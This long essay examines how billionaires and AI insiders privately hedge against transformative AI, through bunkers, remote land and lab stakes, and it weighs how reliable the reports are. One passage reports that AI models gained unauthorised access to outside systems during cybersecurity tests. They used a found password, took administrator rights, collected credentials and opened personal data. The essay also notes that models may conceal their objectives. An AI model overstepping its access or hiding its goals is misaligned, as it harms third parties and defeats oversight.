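# How powerful people hedge privately against transformative AI, and what it signals

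## What counts as a private hedge against transformative AI?

In the summer of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, reportedly told a group of new researchers that the company would build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason at least as well as a person. He added that going in would be optional, according to people who were present. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) relays their accounts from a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

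The remark raises the question of whether a shelter planned by somebody who has seen more of the technology than almost anyone shows what he expects to happen. It also raises the question of whether a person with a shelter, or with a fortune that would survive the upheaval, has less reason to support measures that would protect everybody else. Both questions apply to people besides Sutskever. Others who build, fund or know advanced AI have reportedly prepared refuges, changed how they save, or held on to stakes in AI companies that would pay off if AI remade the economy.

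Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for better or worse. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, adopted the term to set its priorities. Karnofsky's 2016 *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* applied it to AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky meant it to be more inclusive than "AGI" or "superintelligence". It describes an effect on the world and leaves open what sort of machine has that effect. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* later reported that most people who met the definition misunderstood it. The "for better or worse" matters here because a person can be certain that transformative AI is coming and expect it to be good for them.

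### Hedging, insurance and speculation

In finance, a hedge is a position that gains value when something else the owner holds loses value. The CFTC (2023), the US futures regulator, defines a hedger as a trader who takes futures positions opposite to their holdings in the physical market to limit the loss from an adverse price change. A wheat farmer who sells futures in spring makes money on them if the price has dropped by harvest, which offsets the lower price of the crop. Insurance similarly limits losses, but by contract. The customer pays a premium, and the insurer pays out if a named loss occurs. Speculation means taking on a risk in the hope of gain. *Who is a Speculator*, an introductory guide from Futures Fundamentals, presents it as the opposite of hedging.

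Insurance in the strict sense may not be available for an AI catastrophe. Insurers pay each customer's losses from many customers' premiums, which doesn't work when everyone claims at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned prospective investors in October 2026 that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. People who want protection have to put it together from things they can buy or keep.

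A private hedge is something a person buys, holds or prepares that makes them better off in a future they fear, without changing how likely that future is for others. A collective safety measure, by contrast, is a rule, agreement, pause or research effort that lowers AI risk for everyone, including people who did not contribute to it. The boundary is not always clear, because someone who buys new shares from an AI company gives it money to build with and may bring the feared future a little closer. Buying existing shares from an earlier investor mostly does not have this effect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its first public share sale, covers both cases. Anthropic sells some of the shares itself, and existing stockholders sell others, from which the company receives nothing.

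A single purchase can be a hedge, a form of insurance and a speculation at once. Suppose an AI researcher buys a farm in a remote valley for $2 million and spends $30,000 a year on upkeep and supplies. The farm is a hedge because it would shelter the family in a pandemic or a long power failure, and the yearly spending works like an insurance premium. The purchase is also speculation on land prices if the researcher expects other rich people to want farms in the valley soon. The deed wouldn't show which of these motives mattered most, or whether the family simply wanted a place to fish.

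Hedging is hard to tell from speculation even where the data are good. Cheng and Xiong (2014), in *Why Do Hedgers Trade So Much?*, studied traders classed as commercial hedgers in wheat, corn, soybean and cotton futures. If these traders were only protecting their crops, their positions should have moved roughly with expected output. The positions moved much more than that, and the traders tended to sell more futures when prices rose, which Cheng and Xiong call arguably a form of speculation. *Speculation vs Hedging*, a Capital as Power blog post, quotes an official of the futures regulator who says that modern risk management has blurred the line and that some hedgers now choose when to hedge much as a speculator would. Cheng and Xiong could compare trades with expected crop output, but nobody has an equivalent benchmark for judging whether a billionaire's farm is a hedge.

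A holding is a hedge if it pays off when the feared event happens. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies this test to AI shares, using a model that AI agents wrote to the specification of Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board. The feared event is displacement, in which AI output grows while most people's labour income falls. In Chen's baseline, total consumption rises by half but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving the household with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it consumed before. Total dividends also rise by half, and listed AI companies' share of them goes from 15% to 32%. Their dividends therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.32/0.15 = 3.2, and those of other companies by a factor of 1.5 × 0.68/0.85 = 1.2.

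With those ratios, a family that lives on $100,000 of wages and $5,000 a year in dividends from AI shares would lose $25,000 of wages to displacement, while its dividends would rise to $16,000. The extra $11,000 would cover a bit under half the loss. With ordinary shares, the family would have gained $1,000. Because the family is poorer after the fall, an extra dollar also does more good then, about three times as much as before under the risk aversion Chen assumes. The parameters are illustrative and the real ones could be very different, but the reasoning holds with other numbers. If wages instead boomed along with AI profits, the same shares would be a good investment but not a hedge.

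So an observer cannot tell from the shares or the farm which future the owner had in mind. This matters most for the forecast question, which depends on motive. Even a known motive would not show that the owner thought a catastrophe likely, because a rich enough buyer may find a shelter worthwhile at a very low threshold probability (the lowest probability of a catastrophe at which a given hedge is worth its cost to its owner). Motive matters less for the incentive question, because a founder who bought a farm for the fishing and later notices that it could serve as a shelter is as well protected as one who planned it.

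### Which holdings pay in which futures

In the entries below, a refuge is a shelter, remote property, stockpile or second residence prepared for use in a catastrophe. A lab stake means shares, options or other claims on the value of a company developing frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Future | A refuge | Gold or land | A lab stake | Spending now |
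|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad prosperity: AI output grows and most people share in it | Stands idle, or serves as a holiday home | Good land may rise with incomes; gold has no special reason to | Pays well, to an owner who needs it least | Enjoyed, at the price of missed growth |
| Displacement: AI output grows, most people's labour income falls | Some shelter from unrest, no help with lost wages | Rent or resale value, if titles hold | Pays as wages fall, if shareholders keep their rights | Enjoyed, but leaves less to live on later |
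| Catastrophe with survivors | Pays if the owner arrives in time and it keeps out the actual threat | Land may grow food; gold has to wait for trade to resume | Probably nothing: no market to sell in, no court to enforce the claim | Enjoyed beforehand, but leaves no reserves |
| Human extinction | Nothing: nobody survives inside it | Nothing: no owner and no buyer | Nothing: no company and no shareholder | Whatever the owner enjoyed beforehand |

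No hedge in the table helps in every future. A refuge and a lab stake are most useful in different futures, so a founder can consistently have both, and an observer can infer rather little from the combination about which future the founder thinks is more likely.

Financial holdings pay only if property rights survive, which is easy to forget because they ordinarily do. A lab may become enormously valuable without its shareholders being able to collect. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes one way this could happen. The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including company shares, if it pays just compensation. In a simple example, if a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, taking all of them costs about $200 million, and taking a controlling 51% costs $102 million.

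Anthropic would be an odder case. It says one share, held by a company of its founders, will carry 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate class of stock lets a trust elect most of the board. Neither carries any claim on the company's money. Porcaro argues that a government could take only these controlling shares and might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to sell itself. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, but someone else would run the company for other purposes. Porcaro expects lawsuits and sceptical judges, and thinks a seizure may be unlikely soon. But a seizure becomes more likely in emergencies such as a war or a lab on the brink of something dangerous, and these are among the emergencies a stake in a lab might be meant to hedge against.

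A stake in an AI lab also works as a hedge only if money can still buy things. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reports that OpenAI has warned its investors that it may be difficult to know what role money will play after AGI. The stake could pay out in full, but in dollars that no longer buy what is scarce.

The bottom row, extinction, is empty except for the last cell, spending now. Chen's model gives shares a payoff of zero in extinction. In the preface, the only part of the paper Chen wrote unaided, Chen concedes that consumption after extinction is better left undefined because nobody would be left to consume. Spending now doesn't protect anyone from extinction, but it is the one use of money that extinction cannot undo. A person who gave extinction a high probability would therefore have some reason to spend sooner and hardly any reason to buy gold.

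### What insiders may know

An insider is a person or body with non-public knowledge of frontier AI through work, ownership or close contact with an AI company. Powerful insiders do not all know the same things.

- Founders and chief executives can see test results for unreleased models, the training schedule and the accounts, and they help decide what comes out and when.
- Senior researchers often know the models better than their employers' executives do. They may know little about the finances or about talks with governments.
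- Investors see the figures and plans that a company shows them to win their money. That does not have to include the models.
- Large funds, among them funds that belong to states, may hold stakes in several labs and can compare what each one tells them.
- States know what their own agencies have tested. They also know, better than any lab, what they themselves are prepared to regulate, buy or seize.

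People inside AI companies can know startling things about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models got unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. People who run such tests learn the results before investors do, but their knowledge is also limited. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its ability to measure how well its models are aligned (how reliably they pursue the aims their makers intend) may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

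Knowing what a model can do is different from knowing how society will respond to it. A researcher may be sure that next year's model can do an accountant's job and have no idea whether firms will dismiss accountants, whether a legislature will tax the proceeds, or whether crowds will gather outside the data centre. Nearly every cell in the table depends on how society responds. Sutskever's expertise is in neural networks, but his reported reason for a bunker was also a forecast about governments. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces a magazine extract from Hao's book in which the danger is that governments everywhere would covet AGI and the core scientists would need protecting.

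Insiders have already made some of their expectations public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A private hedge by people like these is informative about them only if it reveals something beyond their public estimates.

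### Grades of evidence

Claims about who has hedged, and why, rest on evidence of very uneven quality. From the firmest down, the grades are these:

1. Official record or filing. Land registers and securities filings belong here. They settle that a sale took place or that a company made a statement, and seldom why. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed on its accuracy.
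2. The person's own statement. Amodei's 10–25% is one. Another is a warning from September 2026, which Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, recounts: Amodei said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet. Speakers may exaggerate, joke or have something to sell.
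3. Named witness. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's doctoral adviser, is a named source in Hao's account for the claim that Sutskever thought AGI was imminent in 2023.
4. Anonymous report. The bunker remark itself sits here. It comes from an unnamed researcher who was in the room, and two more unnamed sources told Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. Neither he nor OpenAI answered Fortune's request for comment.
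5. Speculation. Porcaro's seizure scenario is careful legal speculation, since it rests on no reported plan. Most guesses about what a billionaire's land purchase is "really" for are speculation too, and a good deal less careful.

Each grade applies to a single claim, not to the whole article that reports it. The Sutskever story, for example, names a witness for his forecast but not for his remark about a bunker. Even a high grade for a claim about what someone said doesn't show that they bought anything. If Sutskever confirmed the bunker remark word for word, the claim would move up two grades, but there would still be no evidence that anyone had built a bunker.

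## Who has prepared refuges, and was AI the reason?

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trains large AI models, has been building a compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai with an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet (465 square metres). Reporters from Wired found the shelter in planning documents in 2023. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary on tech billionaires' refuges, repeats Wired's report that a passage connects the shelter to the house and that there is an escape exit. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, also reports what seem to be blast-resistant doors and separate supplies of energy and food. The evidence for the shelter itself is of the strongest grade because planning documents are official records.

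Zuckerberg denies that his shelter on Kauai is a doomsday bunker. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* reports that he told Bloomberg it was a "little shelter", and according to RTÉ he compared it to a basement, though it has about twice the floor area of a typical new American house. Its size doesn't show which emergency he has in mind. A reinforced basement with its own power and food would be useful in a hurricane like Iniki, which wrecked much of Kauai in 1992. None of these accounts quotes Zuckerberg naming AI, or any other threat, as the reason for it.

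Huxiu puts the cost of the whole Kauai project, including the land, at more than $270 million, and RTÉ gives a similar figure for the compound of mansions. Nobody has published a figure for the shelter alone. Huxiu's opening summary describes Altman, Zuckerberg and other tycoons spending hundreds of millions of dollars on bunkers and supplies. But the only refuge the article gives a figure for is the Kauai estate, so most of that money presumably went on houses and land.

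Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, though the news came out only in 2017. In 2015 he bought 193 hectares near Wanaka, a lake town on the South Island. He later applied to put up a group of buildings embedded in the hills there, which newspapers described as his bunker. The application was refused because of the harm the buildings would do to the landscape, as RTÉ recounts. The citizenship, the land and the refusal are all matters of official record.

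Thiel's motive is much less certain. Harrison Dupré writes that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses, and *What tech's survivalist billionaires should be doing instead*, a commentary from the business school IMD, presents him as the best example of a mogul who would rather hide than explore. Neither quotes him on this. The 2016 New Yorker profile of Altman mentions a plan for the two men to fly to Thiel's house in New Zealand, but the plan was Altman's and was for a pandemic.

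### Altman's supplies

Sam Altman is unusual in having listed his preparations himself. In October 2016 he was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and was co-chairman of OpenAI, which was less than a year old. While Tad Friend was writing the New Yorker profile of him, Altman told a group of people about his hobbies. SFist (2016) quotes the passage, in which he listed racing cars, of which he had five, flying rented planes around California, and "one odd one—I prep for survival."

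He said he had guns, gold, batteries, water, antibiotics, potassium iodide, gas masks from the Israeli army, and a large piece of land at Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. The evidence is his own statement, one grade below an official record, and nobody seems to have checked the inventory.

Altman also named the threats, and he put a lethal synthetic virus before AI. Later accounts often drop that order, but The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* quotes him at enough length to show it. A Dutch laboratory had modified the H5N1 bird-flu virus to make it far more contagious, and he thought the chance of somebody releasing such a virus within twenty years had become "nonzero". He said the other scenarios most popular with his friends when they were drunk were AI that attacks people, and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce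 resources.

The supplies fit the virus and the bombs better than the AI. Potassium iodide keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine from fallout. Gas masks protect against contaminated air. Antibiotics don't work on viruses, though they would help with the bacterial infections that often follow flu. People store guns, gold and water for almost any breakdown of order, and AI could cause one, but nothing on the list suggests that its owner was thinking about AI in particular.

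Altman's later statements suggest the same thing. He has said in interviews that he has reinforced basements but nothing he would call a bunker, and that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. If he means it, he keeps the basements for some other reason, or for a milder AI-related problem, such as unrest.

Writers have still come to treat the 2016 list as evidence about AI. The Deep Dive republished it in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Altman, under a headline ending "In Case AI Takes Over", which the full quotation in the article contradicts. In autumn 2025, Harrison Dupré described the same guns and gold as resources for an AI-inflicted armageddon. Huxiu's 2026 article opens with the list, presenting it as the preparations of a man who now asks the public to accept some of AI's risks. All three retellings keep the same supplies but replace the virus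 with AI as the reason for them.

### Hoffman's estimate

The figure cited most often on this subject is a guess by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor to OpenAI. In January 2017 the New Yorker writer Evan Osnos asked him how many of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", and he guessed that more than half did. Hoffman was well placed to guess because he knew many of them, but he did not survey them or give a list.

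Osnos had asked about hideaways, in the United States or abroad, and Hoffman said the decision ran parallel to buying a holiday home. A house in a pleasant, remote place would therefore count towards Hoffman's half, so his estimate does not mean that half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have bunkers. Within days of the original, however, domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017) repeated the estimate with an underground bunker as the example of such insurance. IMD used the same example. Huxiu is more careful in limiting the claim to billionaires Hoffman knew and to preparations of some kind. The later discussion of forecasts covers how a base rate this high would affect the evidential value of any single refuge.

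AI was among the reasons in 2017. According to domain-b, some rich people feared a backlash against Silicon Valley as artificial intelligence took people's jobs, and a refuge would keep out angry neighbours. Other fears got more attention. When Osnos appeared on the American radio programme Fresh Air (*Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*), the presenter Terry Gross introduced the subject by listing politics, the economy, the environment, water shortages, the weather, dirty bombs, nuclear war and the end of days, but not AI.

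The people Osnos named were mostly not AI insiders, and their preparations were often modest. Quartz gives a selection:

- Steve Huffman, the chief executive of Reddit, had laser eye surgery because he expected glasses to be hard to replace after a disaster.
- Marvin Liao, a partner at a venture capital firm, bought weapons and took archery classes.
- Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, bought five acres on an island and equipped them with generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition.

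These are named people describing their own purchases, which is decent evidence that they were preparing for something. But eye surgery is useful in any disaster and in ordinary life, so it doesn't show that AI was the reason. Fox News highlighted a more dramatic case from the same article, the head of an investment firm who had an underground bunker and kept a helicopter fuelled at all times, but he spoke anonymously, so nobody can ask him what he feared.

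In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff recounts how a group of unnamed billionaires asked him where to put their bunkers and how to run them. They worried about their own guards, and considered combination locks on the food that only they could open, disciplinary collars for the staff, and robots that could do the guarding and the work if the technology arrived "in time". In that conversation at least, the billionaires wanted intelligent machines as part of the shelter. Rushkoff tried to persuade them to treat their guards well now so that the guards would be loyal later, and reports that they rolled their eyes.

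### Shelters planned by people close to AI

Sutskever's 2023 remark about a bunker differs from all of these because it was plainly about AGI. The bunker's reported purpose was to protect the company's core scientists from covetous governments, so it would have been an employer's precaution, closer to the secure compounds that states build for weapons scientists than to a billionaire's ranch. Huxiu infers that Sutskever was already afraid of his own technology, and he may well have been, but that is not the reported reason for the bunker.

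Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put $500 million into Anthropic, making him one of its largest early investors. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reports that 2023 bankruptcy filings showed FTX-related foundations had discussed buying Nauru, a small Pacific island country, and building shelters there for an event that killed between 50% and 99.99% of the world's population. Nobody carried out the plan.

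Court filings are strong evidence that the discussion took place, but weaker evidence of what the planners feared. The range of deaths in the filings would leave between 800,000 and 4 billion of the world's 8 billion people alive. An engineered pandemic, a nuclear war followed by famine, or an AI catastrophe could each fall anywhere in that range. Bankman-Fried moved in circles that worried a great deal about AI, so AI is a reasonable guess for part of the motive, though still only a guess.

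The people known to have bought land or built shelters either gave no reason or gave several, and Altman, who did mention AI, mentioned a virus first. Sutskever tied a shelter to AGI, but there is no sign that he or OpenAI paid for one. What is missing is a purchase by people at an AI company, made expressly because of AI. In September 2026, many readers thought they had been told of one.

### The land that Anthropic's early staff discussed

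That month, The Wall Street Journal reported on "doomer" culture inside AI companies, where some staff expect the technology to cause a catastrophe. The article linked early Anthropic staff to land in remote parts of the United States where they could go if AI went wrong. Other outlets retold the story within days, but the versions conflict on who was involved, when it happened, and whether anyone had bought anything.

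The Korea Daily ran the story on 27 September under a headline saying that tech workers "buy bunkers", but the article mentions no bunker that any of them bought. Its opening paragraph said only that some of the engineers who had left companies such as Anthropic and Google were seeking to buy remote land, while its last paragraph described Anthropic employees who were scouting properties. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026), a short Chinese item published the same day, reported that several early employees were secretly planning to buy land and build hidden refuges on it. In October, Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), a Russian-language retelling from Azerbaijan, placed serious discussions in the company's early days and stated that the report concerned discussion of such plans, not a completed purchase.

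| Account | Who | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Vesti.az | Employees in Anthropic's early days | Discussing a purchase that had not happened |
| Huxiu, main text | Some early employees | Considering buying land |
| DoNews | Several early employees | Planning to buy land and build on it |
| The Korea Daily, main text | Departing engineers, then Anthropic staff | Seeking land, scouting properties |
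| The Korea Daily, headline | Tech workers | Buying bunkers |
| Huxiu, introduction | Silicon Valley's AI elite | Secretly spending huge sums on underground fortresses |

Vesti.az's version is the most believable. It is the only one that directly addresses whether anyone bought land, and none of the others includes details that a real purchase would leave behind, such as a county, a price or a buyer's name. Some early Anthropic staff probably talked about buying remote land, perhaps seriously. Some may also have looked at properties, but only The Korea Daily reports this, and its article is imprecise elsewhere, describing developers resigning "in droves" but naming only two. All of this is at best secondhand testimony from anonymous sources.

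No one in the table had to invent anything for a conversation about buying land to be reported as a purchase. A person who discusses buying land can fairly be described as considering it, and someone who considers it seriously has something like a plan. A plan to buy land involves looking for it, and a headline writer short of space turns the search into a purchase. Each change is small enough for a busy editor to approve, but together they turn a conversation into a report that people have spent a great deal of money because of their fears.

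A slogan in the story changed in a similar way. The Korea Daily reported that some Anthropic employees had laptop stickers reading "There is no going back to normal". DoNews described a similar phrase as the creed of a private Slack channel where employees rehearse doomsday scenarios. The DoNews version sounds like a movement, while the stickers could have been jokes or expressions of a mood or conviction, depending on the employee.

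The date of the discussions is harder to establish than whether anybody bought land. "Early employees" could mean that people who joined early are talking now, or that the discussions took place when the company was young. Vesti.az chose the second reading, while Huxiu and DoNews describe current discussions, so both remain possible. Anthropic was founded in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the discussions date from then, they reflect what a small group of people already worried about AI believed before they had built anything very powerful. Interest in remote land would be more informative if it dates from 2026, because some of the same people would have had years of access to unreleased models.

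DoNews also reports Anthropic's reply that its more than 3,500 employees hold varied views and that such discussions are a normal part of thinking about the ethics of technology. The item is labeled as AI-generated, so its wording deserves little weight. In the reply as reported, Anthropic neither denies that the discussions happened nor confirms that anyone bought land. The company might not know, since employees have no duty to tell their employer about such purchases.

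### What the available numbers count

Anecdotes like these matter more because good statistics are lacking. New Zealand is the obvious place to look for statistics, since it is so often the destination in the stories. In January 2017, Inverse repeated a claim that 13,000 Americans had expressed interest in living there after Donald Trump's election the previous November. But the prompt was an election, not AI, and expressing interest takes little effort. We can't tell how many of the 13,000 were rich, worked in technology or ever went to New Zealand.

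Investor visa applications would be a better measure, because applicants have to commit real money, but they record nationality and funds, not motive. An American who wants a refuge from AI looks the same on an application as one who wants good schools or dislikes the president. New Zealand also relaxed its investor-visa rules in April 2025, so a rise in American applications after that date could be due to wider eligibility rather than fear of AI.

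Shelter sales are weak evidence for a different reason. Reports of demand usually come from the firms selling the shelters, which have an incentive to say that important people are buying them. Outsiders can't check these claims because the customers tend to want privacy. Even an accurate sales total would combine tornado shelters in Oklahoma with bunkers built for technology executives.

Estate agents might know more about buyers' motives, but what they report is ambiguous. Hoffman told Osnos that when rich people mention buying a house in New Zealand, it works as "kind of a wink, wink" about survival plans, a remark that Fox News and Inverse both repeated. NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* cites a luxury agent who told CNN that none of his clients say they are preparing for the end of the world. The agent's remark is better read at face value, as a sign that buyers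 give other reasons and that some of them are telling the truth. If the clients' silence counted as confirmation of survival plans, every foreign-owned holiday home in New Zealand would be evidence of secret dread.

No one has counted how many senior people at AI companies own a refuge, or compared them with equally rich people in property or oil, who also buy ranches and have bodyguards. No one has established whether purchases among AI staff rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or after any later advance, as we would expect if knowledge of the models were prompting the purchases. Land registers could partly answer these questions, but rich buyers often purchase through companies and trusts.

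### Why the same names recur

Without counts, the impression that AI insiders are preparing refuges comes mostly from press coverage, which is less varied than it looks. Eleven of the accounts cited here draw on two articles in one magazine, Friend's October 2016 profile of Altman and Osnos's January 2017 feature. The anonymous man with the helicopter appears in Fox News and again in IMD. A 2026 Huxiu article about people who build AI includes García Martínez and his island, nine years after Osnos wrote about him and even longer after he worked at Facebook. A reader who came across all eleven accounts over the years could easily mistake them for growing evidence, when most of them repeat the same few interviews.

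Those interviews are also old. Thiel's citizenship and land, Altman's supplies, and everything Osnos described came years before ChatGPT. FTX collapsed the month ChatGPT was released. Zuckerberg had been acquiring land on Kauai for most of a decade when reporters described the shelter. None of this rules out foresight, and Altman was already at OpenAI when he spoke to Friend. But these people can't have been reacting to what the models of 2025 or 2026 could do, and articles that present their purchases as the latest sign of alarm at AI get the order of events wrong. Fear of catastrophe among people who can afford to act on it goes back much further. Quartz recalls President Kennedy encouraging Americans to build bomb shelters, when the danger was the main concern of official policy and the advice was addressed to everybody.

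Press coverage can't show how common refuges are, because newspapers don't run stories about people who haven't prepared one, and reporters hear about only some of those who have. Suppose that AI companies employ 400 senior people, that 20 of them own refuges, and that reporters hear about half of those. The public gets ten stories. If 200 owned refuges but were more discreet, so that reporters heard about only one in twenty, the public would still get ten stories, even though ownership would be 50% rather than 5%.

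The coverage could therefore mislead in either direction. It exaggerates when it repeats the same few names and reports talk as purchases, and it understates if Hoffman was right that people in his circle bought such places and only hinted at them. The motive reporters give for owning a remote house can also depend on when they write. An owner described in 2017 as a survivalist worried about nuclear war and politics would be described in 2026 as afraid of AI if he works anywhere near the field.

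## Would a refuge protect anyone from an AI catastrophe?

A refuge will work against some threats and not others, whatever its owner was afraid of. Hubbard, a shelter manufacturer whose quoted prices average $500,000, told Fortune (2024) that his bunkers are good for anything from a tornado to a pandemic or an erupting volcano. AI could lead to disaster in several ways, and a shelter would have to do very different things to protect against each. The entries below are rough judgements.

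| Catastrophe | What a refuge must supply | For how long | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered germ that spreads between people | Distance from others, masks, food | Until a vaccine or treatment, perhaps a year or two | Somebody brings the infection in |
| Engineered germ that persists outdoors | Sterile air and water, safe waste disposal | Years, possibly for good | A leak, a dead fan, a careless exit |
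| Failure of power and supply networks | Water, food, heat, medicine, electricity | Weeks to a year or more | Spare parts and medical care run out |
| War over AI | Distance from targets, cover from fallout, then food | Weeks for fallout, up to a decade for crops | No warning; a state seizes the place |
| Unrest after mass job loss | Distance, obscurity, guards | As long as the anger lasts | Guards leave or turn on the owner |
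| Hostile AI in control | Concealment and complete self-sufficiency | Indefinitely | Almost everywhere |

### Pandemics and the pathogen shelter

AI might help someone make a dangerous germ that they could not have made alone. If it spread from person to person, the owner of a refuge would mainly have to avoid people. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that protective equipment would basically be enough for a while against something like flu or COVID. The kind of reusable rubber respirator he recommends filters out about 99% of particles and can go six months without new filters. A remote house stocked with food would protect its owner even better.

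A germ that survives outdoors is much harder to keep out. Among such germs, specialists worry most about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might not recognise them, and they could infect animals and plants as well as people, so the wind could carry them indoors from an infected tree. Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release would be catastrophic between 10% and 80%.

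Ulrik Horn, who has started a company to sell shelters against mirror bacteria, describes a simple design. A fan pushes outside air through several filters in a row and into a sealed plastic tent. This keeps the air pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air flows out through any small crack and germs can't drift in. Strong gusts could overcome that pressure, so Horn wants the tent inside a garage, barn or warehouse.

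The number of filters a refuge needs depends on how much air its occupants breathe. Horn allows 40 cubic metres a day for each of four people, or about 60,000 cubic metres a year, and rounds this up to 100,000. In the worst dust storms on record, a cubic metre of air held about 10 million microbes, so a year of such air would carry a trillion microbes to the filters. To keep the chance that even one gets through to 1%, the filters must let through no more than one in 100 trillion. A single high-grade filter of the type Horn cites lets through one in 2,000. If each filter worked as well as the one before it, four in a row would let through one in 16 trillion, so the refuge would need five.

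Real filters have not met that standard in tests. At Los Alamos, filters in series built to contain plutonium dust let through one particle in a trillion on average and one in ten billion at worst. On Horn's assumptions, about one microbe a year would reach the people in the tent on average, and about a hundred at worst. Horn is fairly certain that the design can close the gap. That may be unnecessary, because Snyder-Beattie expects mirror bacteria to be present almost everywhere in tiny traces rather than in dust-storm quantities. At 1,000 microbes per cubic metre, even the worst Los Alamos result would meet Horn's 1% target.

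Horn expects the first commercial version of this shelter to sell for $39,000. That price covers the tent, filters, water steriliser and waste system for up to four people. The components cost about $20,200. Horn separately estimates that materials for a year of protection could cost less than $10,000 per person. This estimate also includes solar power, stored food, a protective suit and decontamination equipment, for a total of $46,400, or $7,733 each for six people. It excludes labour and company overheads, and it depends on fitting six people in the shelter. With four, the same calculation gives $11,000 each.

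A household might improvise something similar for less. Snyder-Beattie said that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and that people might make filters out of fibreglass insulation. He added that someone needs to test the idea.

The air supply may be easier to manage than waste or trips outside. The occupants have to remove up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything back in, and anyone who goes outside wears a suit that lets through up to one particle in 50,000, far more than the filters do. A commenter on Horn's post thought that a few months inside was probably achievable, but that years would take much more testing. Horn would count it a success if 70% of the shelters worked in a crisis, and sees them as a way to keep people alive while others make the outside habitable again. If nobody outside manages that,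 the shelters only delay the danger to the occupants.

### Networks, war and unrest

An ordinary private refuge is probably most useful against an AI-assisted attack on power and supply networks. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, points out that modern production depends on many specialised systems, including electricity, water, transport and medicine, and that a long failure of any one of them can make the others fail. Even an unfortified farmhouse with a well, solar panels and a year's food avoids most of these dependencies for a while. But eventually someone will need insulin or a surgeon, or the solar equipment will break and need a replacement from a factory abroad.

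Governments could go to war to stop a rival from getting transformative AI first. If the war went nuclear, a shelter would first have to keep out fallout, whose radiation fades quickly. By a civil-defence rule of thumb, radiation falls to a tenth of its level with each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. But the owner has to be inside before the fallout arrives, and missiles give little warning. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) raises this problem even for the bunkers that the US government built for its own leaders.

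If smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun, the difficulty would be food. A forum post on *the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* estimates that survivors would have to do without traditional farming for a decade at most. At Horn's price of $1,200 per person per year, ten years' food for ten people would cost $120,000, which a billionaire could easily afford. Protecting it from starving neighbours for ten years would be harder. Hanson therefore thinks refuges may need to be isolated, well defended or secret.

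Islands far from the fighting look like better refuges than bunkers. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island states on location, population, resources and society, and ranked Australia first, then New Zealand and Iceland. A follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, scored them 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (2022), Boyd and Wilson argue that some southern islands might also survive a nuclear winter.

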